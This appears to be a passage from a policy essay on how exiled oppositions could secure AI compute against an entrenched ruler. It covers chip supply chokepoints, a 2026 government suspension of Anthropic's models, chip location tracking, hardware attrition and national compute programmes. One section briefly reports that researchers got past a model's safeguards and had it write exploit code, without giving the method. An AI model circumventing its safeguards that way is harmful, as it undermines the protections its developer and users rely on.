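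Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Data centres don't buy these machines, so a cut-off would affect the exiles only through the factories that make their chips. Machines already installed would keep working for a while, but they need spare parts and visits from ASML's engineers. Faisal reports that a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. Factories can replace some of this equipment with older machines that print each layer in several steps, but this costs more and produces more faulty chips.

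*High-bandwidth memory.* This memory sits in stacks beside the processor in the same package, so if one stack fails, the owner normally has to replace the whole module. Only the three companies in the table make it in large quantities, and it was already scarce in 2026. Two of the three are Korean, but since December 2024 Washington has restricted their sales to China too, under the same kind of rule it used against Huawei. Chinese companies are developing their own.

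*Software and firmware.* Firmware is the low-level program that starts a device and controls its basic functions. Nvidia signs its firmware and its chips reject altered versions, so the exiles could not fix flaws in it themselves. They could keep using the software and firmware they already had, but new security holes would stay open, and in time new models might need newer software. Keeping the machines off the internet would make those holes much less urgent. AMD publishes more of its source code, which would favor its chips if the exiles were choosing what to buy.

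*Cloud operator.* A company that rents out chips can close the exiles' account at once, and if it is American, the ruler can order it to. A Portuguese company would be safer, but it would still want more chips from Nvidia. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia now asks *neoclouds*, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, who their customers are before allocating chips to them. A neocloud that expected trouble might drop the exiles without being ordered to.

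The American rule of November 2026 on renting compute to Chinese companies could serve as a model for such an order, because it restricts data centres abroad based on who their customers are. The rule applies above 12 million points of processing performance. If it counts points as earlier American chip rules did, an H100 has about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips, fewer than the exiles' 1,000.

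The host state can cut off electricity immediately, but the ruler can't unless he attacks the grid or withholds fuel he supplies to the host. Batteries would last minutes and diesel generators perhaps a day or two without new deliveries. At the rate the Colossus data center used power in early 2025, 1,000 chips need about 1.5 megawatts, enough for 1,250 households. The exiles could build their own solar or gas plant for a site that size, but a site as large as Colossus would be much harder to supply that way.

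Most international banks need access to dollars, so they tend to drop anyone under American sanctions, even where local law doesn't require it. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, described losing bank services and accounts with American companies after the United States sanctioned him in 2025, though he lived and worked in Europe. The exiles could pay for several years of electricity and rent in advance, or use a state bank in the host country willing to take the risk.

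An American ruler would therefore control, or could pressure, someone at nearly every layer except electricity. A Chinese ruler would have far less leverage. His best option would be to restrict raw materials, since China refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking equipment requires. In October 2025 Beijing announced controls on foreign products, including advanced chips, that contain even small amounts of rare earths, but suspended the controls a month later.

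### Eighteen days in June

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how fast a government can cut off a remote service. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was only for a few trusted partners who used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

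The Commerce Department's letter arrived on the afternoon of Friday 12 June. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within hours the company had switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic called the flaw minor and later reported that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

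The legal basis was doubtful. The department often sends companies private letters to stop chip sales to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but it had never restricted a model so broadly. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, says the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but Anthropic had already obeyed, so the legal doubts did not stop the restriction from taking effect. Exiles would also lose access before a court heard their case, and the ruler might have chosen the judges.

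On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable was available worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them.

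The episode showed that a government can cut off a remote service worldwide in an evening, without a new law or published criteria. Customers who bought Fable through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same moment as direct customers, because the order applied to Anthropic. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

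Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, since it may have responded to a real security concern. This is a fair point about Washington's motives, as American customers lost the models too and the controls ended after 18 days. But an entrenched government would have the same powers and worse motives. Its task would also be easier, because closing a few hundred exiles' accounts doesn't require checking every user's nationality.

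Chips abroad kept working. The department could stop the service by giving an order to one company in California because, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the weights never leave the developer's servers.

### From the diffusion rule to a private letter

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import advanced chips fairly freely, countries under an arms embargo could get almost none, and everyone else faced caps. The rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

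In May 2025, before most of the rule's obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule, and it did not replace it. The rule would have both hurt and helped an opposition. Its caps would have limited compute in most of the world and left more of it in the United States and allied countries, where an American ruler has the most influence. But a potential host could at least have looked up which tier it was in.

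The repeal left in place the export control laws behind the rule, and the department used them in June 2026. By October the administration had a framework for reviewing new models before release, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it had not published the framework. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. The repeal therefore gives a host very little to rely on.

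In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain where this kind of power comes from. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state that controls a hub can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples were the internet and the messaging system that banks use for payments. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to AI and call the June order a chokepoint being closed.

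The panopticon effect is also a risk for exiles. Anthropic required customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get past the safeguards. That is a sensible precaution against hackers, but a ruler who took over the company could read a month of the opposition's plans before closing its accounts, and he might prefer to leave them open so that he could keep reading.

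States that use chokepoints give others a reason to build alternatives. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny them in a crisis. Europe and China built their own satellite navigation systems, Galileo and BeiDou, which together cost tens of billions of dollars. A ruler who often cuts off AI services may likewise lose some of his control over them as others build alternatives, but probably too slowly to help the people he cuts off first.

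### Finding a chip and switching it off

To act against chips in the exiles' own building, a ruler has to know where the chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run its tracking program, Fleet Intelligence, to help prevent smuggling. The program already covers more than 100,000 chips. It assesses their location from server data and the time signals take to travel, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

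Timing works because nothing travels faster than light. In a fibre-optic cable, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a trusted computer in Lisbon sends a chip a random number and receives the chip's signed reply 0.4 milliseconds later. The round trip is at most 80 kilometres, so the chip is within 40 kilometres of the computer. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. In practice, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

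This kind of check can confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, but it can't find a chip that its owner never connects to a network. Exiles who bought their servers outright could keep them offline, though suppliers might then refuse to sell them any more. A ruler who already knows where a site is has little need for the check.

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a way of verifying whether exported chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't, such as signals from the chips or periodic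 inspections. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements potentially infeasible, but Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The Chip Security Act does not require a way to switch chips off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause in the 2025 text saying that it should not be read as requiring a kill switch or chips that work only in permitted areas. Foster wants to go further, and plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. The licence would be checked before the chip could connect.

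If such licences had to be renewed, a ruler could disable the exiles' chips just by not renewing the licences. Hardware in Portugal would then be almost as easy to cut off as Fable was in June. The licences would also make smuggled chips useless, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends something similar to keep chips from terrorists. A licensing body that included several governments might keep most of that benefit without letting one ruler disable the chips alone.

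Chips made before any law requiring a built-in way to disable them are safer for an opposition. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches. If a later government forced Nvidia to write firmware that disabled existing chips, the exiles could refuse to install it. A licence check built into the next generation would be unavoidable, so an opposition might do better with older chips, even if newer ones are several times faster.

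### How a stranded cluster shrinks

Chips that nobody can disable still break. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during 54 days of a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s, 148 faults in the chips and 72 in their memory interrupted the work. Those 220 faults amount to about 1.3 per 100 chips, or about 9 per 100 over a full year at that rate.

This probably overstates permanent losses. Some faulty chips work again after a restart or repair, and new equipment tends to fail more often in its first months. If a third of the faults were permanent, the loss would be 3% a year. A cluster of 1,000 chips that loses a fraction *f* each year has 1,000 × (1 − *f*)ᵗ left after *t* years.

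Models like Kimi K3 need all eight chips in a server, so how many servers can run them also depends on whether technicians can move working chips between broken servers. The last two columns show how many of the original 125 servers would still have eight working chips.

| Years | Chips left at 3% a year | Chips left at 9% a year | Full servers at 9%, moving chips | Full servers at 9%, without moving chips |
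|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 910 | 113 | 59 |
| 3 | 913 | 754 | 94 | 13 |
| 5 | 859 | 624 | 78 | 3 |
| 10 | 737 | 389 | 48 | 0 |

After five years at the higher rate, good technicians could keep 78 servers running, while an operator without them would have three. The gap would be smaller for small models, which run on one chip. The calculation leaves out fans, power supplies and network equipment, but the exiles could buy most of those from many companies.

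The later rows are more doubtful because old equipment may fail faster. Large cloud companies usually expect servers to last five or six years, and in 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six to five because AI technology was changing quickly. These accounting estimates reflect when a company expects to replace a server as well as when it might break, so exiles with no alternative would run theirs for longer.

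They could also buy spares while they were still able to. If 9% of chips fail each year and spares don't fail on the shelf, keeping 1,000 chips running for five years takes about 450 replacements. That is 57 extra servers, or about $24 million at the dealer Exxact's asking price for a B300 server.

In a contest with the ruler's AI, the exiles would fall behind long before their hardware wore out, because others would keep buying chips. If the exiles bought nothing for two years and lost 9% of their chips each year, they would still have 83% of their chips but only about 13% of their original share of the world's compute, even if the world's compute grew at the slower of Epoch AI's two rates.

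### Bombs and drones

A ruler could also destroy the data centre. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Amazon's cloud business reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The attacks caused structural damage and cut off power, and water from the fire-fighting caused further damage. Amazon's account does not establish whether the attackers were targeting computing power in particular.

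Cloud companies spread their services over several sites, called availability zones, so that services keep running if one site is lost. In the Emirates the strikes hit two of three zones, and many services failed. Backups a few dozen kilometres apart protect well against a fire, but a war can damage several of them at once.

A data centre the size of Colossus is easy to find from the air and depends on large transformers that can take years to replace. The exiles' 1,000 chips would fit in an ordinary industrial building. They could also split the chips evenly among ten sites, in different towns or countries, so that an attack on one site would destroy only a tenth of them. Running a model is easy to divide among sites because each server can work separately, but training a large model is much harder to divide because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly.

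An open attack on a data centre in Portugal would be an attack on a NATO member, so a ruler would be more likely to use hackers or arsonists, whose actions he could deny, and to reserve missiles for host countries with no strong allies. If he did go to war, the exiles could do little to stop him with chips alone.

### The ruler needs the same suppliers

The strongest reason to doubt that a ruler would cut off supply is that he depends on foreign suppliers too. No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that even the United States and China rely on foreign lithography and on factories in Taiwan. If an American ruler stopped Nvidia from selling to Europe, the Netherlands could stop ASML from servicing machines in American factories, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

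Such a threat could be powerful because any one of these countries can halt production by itself. But rebuilding supply for the exiles is hard because it takes the cooperation of all of these countries, including the United States. ASML's most advanced machines, for example, use light sources that the company makes in San Diego, so the Dutch could punish the ruler without being able to sell the exiles anything.

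A complete halt in the supply of new chips would still help the exiles in one way, because their share of the world's compute would stop shrinking if everyone's existing chips failed at the same rate. The ruler would keep his lead but could no longer extend it by adding hardware. He might still improve his models on the chips he had, and he could move chips from entertainment or advertising to surveillance.

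The supplier countries might not be willing to make the threat. Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter China, and South Korea has American troops on its soil, so their governments might decide that the exiles' data centre was not worth a quarrel with Washington. The ruler could also try to avoid a confrontation by selling chips to everyone except the exiles, so that no supplier country lost enough to retaliate.

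China would be easier to confront, because the Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean governments already restrict some sales to it. But China has had years to adapt to those restrictions and makes some of its own chips, so cutting sales further would slow a Chinese ruler's AI but not stop it.

Mutual dependence protects the exiles mainly if their hosts treat an attack on the exiles' compute supply as an attack on their own. A government is more likely to do that when its hospitals, companies and armed forces use the same machines. The ruler could then hardly cut off the exiles without cutting off the whole host country, which would have reason to retaliate even if it cared little about the exiles.

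## Public and multinational computing as insurance

Several governments are buying their own AI computers so that their hospitals, companies and armed forces can keep working if a foreign supplier withdraws its models, as happened in June 2026. None of them is doing this for exiles, but if an opposition ever gets to use a large cluster abroad, it will probably be one that the host country built to protect itself against such a withdrawal.

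As with fire insurance, a government pays every year for computing capacity that it may never need, because losing access to AI when a ruler entrenches himself in Washington or Beijing would cost far more. Suppose the chance of such a cut-off is 2% a year, the loss would be €100 billion, and a national cluster running slightly older models would prevent 30% of it. The cluster is then worth 2% of €30 billion, or €600 million a year. Unlike fire insurance, it also has some use in years without a cut-off, because researchers can work on it.

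### When the insurance fails

That figure assumes the cluster will work when the government needs it. If there is only a 25% chance of that, the cluster is worth €150 million a year. Its value depends on its reliability after the cut-off, which may have little to do with its reliability beforehand. A backup contract with an American cloud company might work on 99.9% of days and still be worthless here, because the coup that creates the need for it also puts the company under the ruler's command.

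Too many governments may also need help at once. An insurer can easily pay for one burnt house but may go bankrupt if an earthquake destroys a whole city. A coup in Washington would send America's allies looking for spare chips at the same time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, only about 10% of the computing power used for frontier AI is outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's newer estimate for all AI compute is 18%, but American companies own part of that.

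The ruler may instead take over the country that set up a public cluster as insurance. His government would already own the cluster, so he would not have to seize it.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They recommend storing the weights locally, with enough chips to run them, and regularly practising the switch to the fallback model. In June 2026, the US government similarly told its national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers.

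### Running a model and training one

The cost of this insurance depends mostly on whether a government wants to run good models or train the best ones. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running open-weight or licensed models for a government and its critical infrastructure costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language adds a few million per model, and staff to test and operate the systems add tens of millions a year.

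At the dealer Exxact's price of about $415,000 per server, a government could buy about 120 servers for $50 million. Each would be just able to hold Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends running the model on groups of at least 64 chips, or eight servers, so 120 servers would make 15 groups. That might serve the government's ministries well, but not its whole population.

Training a frontier model costs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. The cost of the final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and faster since 2020. Even at the 2.4-fold rate, a government that paid $500 million for a frontier run this year would need about $2.9 billion for one in 2028.

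Training a model well behind the frontier is much cheaper than training a frontier model. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, a determined state can always build last year's model. For example, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a group led by SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, from scratch in about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. That is at most 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5 million at $2 an hour, roughly what Hyperstack charged in July to rent the slightly older H100. Salaries, data and failed attempts would add to that.

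A country that can run models but not train them depends on others to publish new ones. If open releases stopped, the ability to train even modest models could keep a reserve from becoming completely outdated. Neither capability gives an opposition parity with a ruler who controls a frontier developer, but either is enough for tasks that require only a fixed level of model performance.

### The programmes so far

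Europe has the most elaborate plan. EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, counts 19 *AI factories* in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion. These are supercomputing centres that also help companies and researchers use the machines. The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has computing power equivalent to about 24,000 H100 chips. A second large machine, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

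In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven much larger *gigafactories*. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each and three at least 100,000 each. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) puts the planned cost at €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money. Most of the public money is still uncertain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed €1 billion, which participating countries must at least match, and that another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

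The bidding has gone slowly. EuroHPC JU had received no bids when it moved the deadline in October from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders often wait until the last days, so this alone proves little. But in November it again extended the deadline for one of the two groups of sites, to February 2027, because some countries had not finished their budgets. The EU wants the sites working by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

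Woodward and Rogoyski and CNAS provide most of the figures for the other programmes in this table.

| Programme | Size | Money | Who controls it | Late 2026 | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | 19 sites; 24,000 H100-equivalents at the largest | €2.6 billion | EuroHPC JU and host countries | JUPITER running, others in development | Imported chips |
| EU gigafactories | Up to 7 sites; at least 600,000 H100-equivalents in all | €30 billion planned, mostly private | Private consortia under EU-controlled leaders | Bidding | Imported chips, probably foreign customers |
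| Britain | 21 exaFLOPS of public AI compute | £2 billion to expand it by 2030 | British government | Running and expanding | American frontier models |
| Japan | Selected models and data centres | With the UAE, nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment | Japanese government and companies | In progress | Global supply chains |
| United Arab Emirates | 5-gigawatt campus planned | About $148 billion since 2024, at home and abroad | The state, on American export terms | Partly running | American chips and operators |
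| Saudi Arabia | 2,200 megawatts planned | Over $100 billion planned | HUMAIN, a state-backed company | In development | American technology rules |

These programmes are small compared with the largest private ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Colossus 2, the successor to xAI's Colossus, has about 550,000 current-generation chips and is planned to reach a million. The seven gigafactories would have to provide the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, a chip released in 2022. One American company therefore already has more computing power in one cluster than the EU requires of all seven sites in 2028, though bidders may exceed the minimum. Britain's main public machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

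Woodward and Rogoyski describe Britain's plan as buying the ability to run, test and adapt models, with a British open-weight model due in late 2026 and a £750 million supercomputer planned for 2030. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the plan has three tiers of compute: public, private but in Britain, and abroad through foreign partners. The third tier would be of little use as insurance against a foreign partner's own government.

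Switzerland has trained a model, Apertus, from scratch. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) places it below the frontier, along with every other national model built this way. But the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and it does that better than Meta's Llama Scout. Exiles might also want a model like this because neither an American nor a Chinese ruler commands its developers, so it is less likely to have a hidden loyalty to one of them.

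The Gulf states have money and electricity, but they have accepted close ties to Washington in return for chips. The Emirates agreed to American export conditions and to limits on working with China. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" AI cloud runs in a data centre region of the American company Oracle. It has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and a budget of $3.54 billion, but an American ruler could quickly cut off American support for it. The site would be safer for a Chinese opposition, but the Gulf monarchies have no obvious wish to help exiles restore elections anywhere.

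### What the index of partners shows

CNAS's Sovereign AI Index is the best available count of these efforts. It covers government-backed projects outside the United States and China that put public money into computing, models or data. The first edition, from April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* by Pablo Chavez, a co-author of the index. About 70% disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those projects involved an American company.

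By the August update the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries. The share with no disclosed foreign partner had risen from 31% to 37%, and about half of the new projects since January had none. The increase reflects a real change in what governments say they want, but it overstates their independence, because a project with no foreign partner can still run on imported chips. Nvidia alone supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and CNAS finds it hard to envision any project outside China that would soon be wholly independent of American technology.

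National models often have American origins too. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which open model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Relying on Llama matters much less than relying on foreign chips, because Meta cannot take back the copies. A count of foreign partners that treats chip suppliers, cloud operators and downloaded models alike is therefore a poor guide to how a project would fare after a cut-off. A project that owns its chips and stores its weights locally could run for years, while one that rents an American cloud might last a day.

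### Pooled designs

If ten countries shared a cluster of 100,000 chips, each would pay $300 million to $500 million, about what some of them already spend alone. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend such pooling for small states. The harder questions are who owns the weights, who can block their use, and what happens when a ruler seizes control of a member country.

One much-discussed model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund jointly and govern with one vote each. Members of a similar laboratory for AI would presumably own its models jointly. If it had 25 members, a ruler who took over one member country could not outvote the other 24, but he could block any decision that required unanimity.

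Where the laboratory kept the weights might matter more than its voting rules. If all the weights were at one site, the host country's police could enter it even if the treaty forbade it. If every member country had a copy, a ruler who took over any one of them would also have the model, and the other members could not get it back. Storing encrypted copies with a split key would reduce both risks, except at the site where the laboratory ran the model.

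Expulsion would also be slow. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, a non-member, in November 2024, two years and nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A ruler could learn a great deal from a shared AI laboratory in that time.

Hadshar told Qureshi that she worries about putting all AI development into one international institution. This worry seems right, since a ruler would need to capture only that institution. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer something like Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. In their version, an international body would give contracts to several competing frontier developers. This would be useful as insurance only if the contracts required copies of the weights for the consortium, stored in other member countries. If only the developers kept the weights, a ruler who took over their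 country would control them.

Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American company Comsat began with about 61% of the vote. A later agreement capped any member's vote at 40%. If an AI consortium had the same cap and needed a two-thirds majority to release a model, a captured United States with 40% of the vote could not force a decision through, but it could block every release. To prevent this, the treaty would have to bar members from voting on their own cases. Even that might fail if two members protected each other. The EU can suspend a country's voting rights only after all the other governments agree that it has seriously breached the union's values, and for years the governments of Hungary and Poland each promised to block such a finding against the other.

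A coalition of middle powers would exclude the United States and China, so neither could veto its decisions. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still has influence over how others' models are used. The coalition would therefore start without its own frontier weights, but it could run open models, or train weaker ones and keep a copy in each country. If it divided its chips equally among five countries and a ruler took over one country, the other four would keep 80% of the chips. Each site would need to be able to work alone, because a ruler who controlled the central scheduling software could disrupt the rest.

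It is doubtful that these countries would stick together under pressure. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the AI rules they examined in twenty middle-power jurisdictions were in binding law. Although this evidence concerns regulation rather than shared computing, it suggests that governments find declarations easier than commitments. They also cite Chatham House's argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. If that crisis were a coup in Washington, the coalition would be trying to buy its first chips just after losing its main supplier.

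### Computing time for another country's opposition

No existing programme appears to have rules for giving compute to a foreign opposition. The EU's gigafactory law, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), does cover foreign users, but it allows an agreement with a non-EU country to set the terms on which organisations controlled from that country use the sites. An opposition party whose leaders were still at home might therefore depend on an agreement that the ruler had signed. Exiles who settled in Portugal and founded an organisation there would probably not have this problem, since the organisation's owners would live in the EU.

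They could also try to buy computing time. EuroHPC JU opens the gigafactories to customers worldwide. The EU will buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states will at least match that spending. Most of the remaining hours will be for sale. However, Open Future points out that large American cloud companies may be among the main customers, and that the sites' sovereignty conditions may not cover the services those companies run there. An American ruler could then order these companies to stay and use up the sites' capacity, or to leave and deprive the operator of much of its income. Either order would make it harder for a small customer he disliked to rely on the site.

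A simpler option is for a friendly government to give exiles some of its own computing time. According to EuroHPC JU, each member state decides how to use the time it receives, so Portugal could do this without asking 26 other governments. If it could spare the equivalent of 1% of a 100,000-chip site, the exiles would have 1,000 chips. Exiled researchers with university posts could also apply for time on public machines like their colleagues, but only for research, not for running an opposition.

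A host would still have good reasons to refuse. Its government paid for the computing capacity as insurance for its own people, and after a cut-off its ministries and hospitals would want every chip. It would also hope to keep buying replacements from the ruler's country, or from suppliers he could pressure, and openly equipping his opponents would put those purchases at risk. If the exiles used the machines to hack his government, he could plausibly accuse the host of intervening in his country's affairs, and he might respond by giving the host's own opposition better AI.

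A written rule could make it harder for a host country to refuse exiles. Before any coup, a group of countries could set aside a small share of their public computing time for exiled journalists, researchers and election monitors, let an independent committee allocate it, and exclude hacking and weapons work. The host could then tell the ruler that the exiles were using a standing programme open to people from many countries. He might not believe it, but he would find it harder to demand that one host make an exception for him. The host could still close the programme, and would be most tempted to do so in the first weeks after a cut-off, when its own services were short of chips.

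## Exiled researchers and the powers that host them

Computing time abroad is of little use to an opposition that lacks people with the skill to exploit it. Model weights do not record the failed training runs that came before or why the developers gave up on them, but researchers remember much of this. When a training run goes wrong, an experienced engineer may recognise the fault from a run two years earlier. Experience also helps a team with a month of computing time decide which of twenty ideas to try first, and it allows a team that loses its model to train another.

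Much of this knowledge is hard to write down, so it moves with the people who have it. Its value is also hard to measure, because good researchers tend to gather in good laboratories, and their effects are difficult to separate. Economists have got around this problem by studying what happened after Nazi Germany drove out many of its scientists.

### What Germany lost

On 7 April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government passed a law to remove civil servants, who included most professors, if they were of Jewish descent or if it considered them politically unreliable. German universities had dismissed 1,111 of their 7,266 researchers, or about 15%, by the end of 1934, according to a count published in 1937. Some departments lost more than half their staff and others lost nobody. Because the law selected people by ancestry and politics, these differences had little to do with the quality of the departments'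 research. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used them in several studies.

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) studies doctoral students of mathematics in Germany, where the subject lost 18% of its professors in two years. It measures a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its staff, and compares students whose departments lost professors with students whose departments did not. A one-standard-deviation rise in quality, roughly the typical gap between a department and the average, increased a student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points and added 6.3 lifetime citations, when the average student received about 11. Students in Göttingen and Berlin therefore lost a great deal when their teachers left. The data cover only students in Germany, so they can't show how much the exiles' new students gained.

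The colleagues who stayed were less affected. The working paper *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938. Losing people from the same department did not measurably reduce a scientist's output, even when they worked in the same specialism. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced it by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Only co-authors from the previous four years made a difference, and scientists who lost a very good one also published less of the work they did without that person. The study does not establish what the remaining scientists missed, which might have been ideas, criticism or someone to keep up with. But it suggests that an opposition should focus more on bringing out small groups who already work together than on recruiting famous individuals.

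Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the Nazi dismissals of scientists with the wartime bombing of university buildings. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower in the long run. When it lost 10% of its facilities, output fell by 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered.

That ratio probably doesn't hold for AI, though if it did, an opposition should spend its money on people before chips. A chemist in the 1930s needed far less equipment than someone training a large model does now, and frontier developers are short of chips as well as talent. The study also compares departments with one another, so its estimates exclude any harm that Nazi rule did to all of them equally.

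All three studies measure damage to the country the scientists left. That damage alone helps an opposition, since a ruler whose best researchers emigrate has a weaker AI industry even if they never work in the field again. He therefore has a reason to stop them from leaving.

### What America gained

The expulsions spread to Austria after Germany annexed it in 1938. German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 chemists, 26 of whom found work in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) measured the émigrés' effect on American patents. They found that academic chemists from the two countries had taken out American patents in 166 fields, and that émigrés had patents in 60 of them. They then counted only the patents of American inventors, so that the émigrés' own inventions would not inflate the result.

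In the average émigré field, Americans' patents rose from 149 a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards, compared with a rise from 218 to 249 in the comparison fields. After adjusting for the age of each field, foreign patents and other factors, Moser and colleagues estimate the gain at 75 patents per field per year, or 31% of the average in the comparison fields.

Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, the study also looked at fields in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career. This method gives a larger gain of 71%. One likely reason is that prejudice kept émigrés out of some of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The 71% applies only to fields that émigrés worked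 in because of their earlier research, and both figures become less certain if each field is allowed its own pre-war trend. Neither covers physics, where much of the émigrés' work was secret and led to few patents.

The gain came almost entirely from newcomers. American chemists already active in these fields did not become more productive, but the émigrés drew in other people, most of whom had never held a patent in any of the 166 fields. The effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when many of the émigrés were near or past retirement.

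So exiles' knowledge can outlast them, but by then it belongs to the country that took them in. Each student an exile trains makes the host a little less dependent on that exile, which leaves the exile with less to bargain with. An effect that took twenty years to peak would be far too slow to counter a ruler whose AI improves every few months, though it might still help a country rebuild after he had gone.

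### The bomb that exiles proposed

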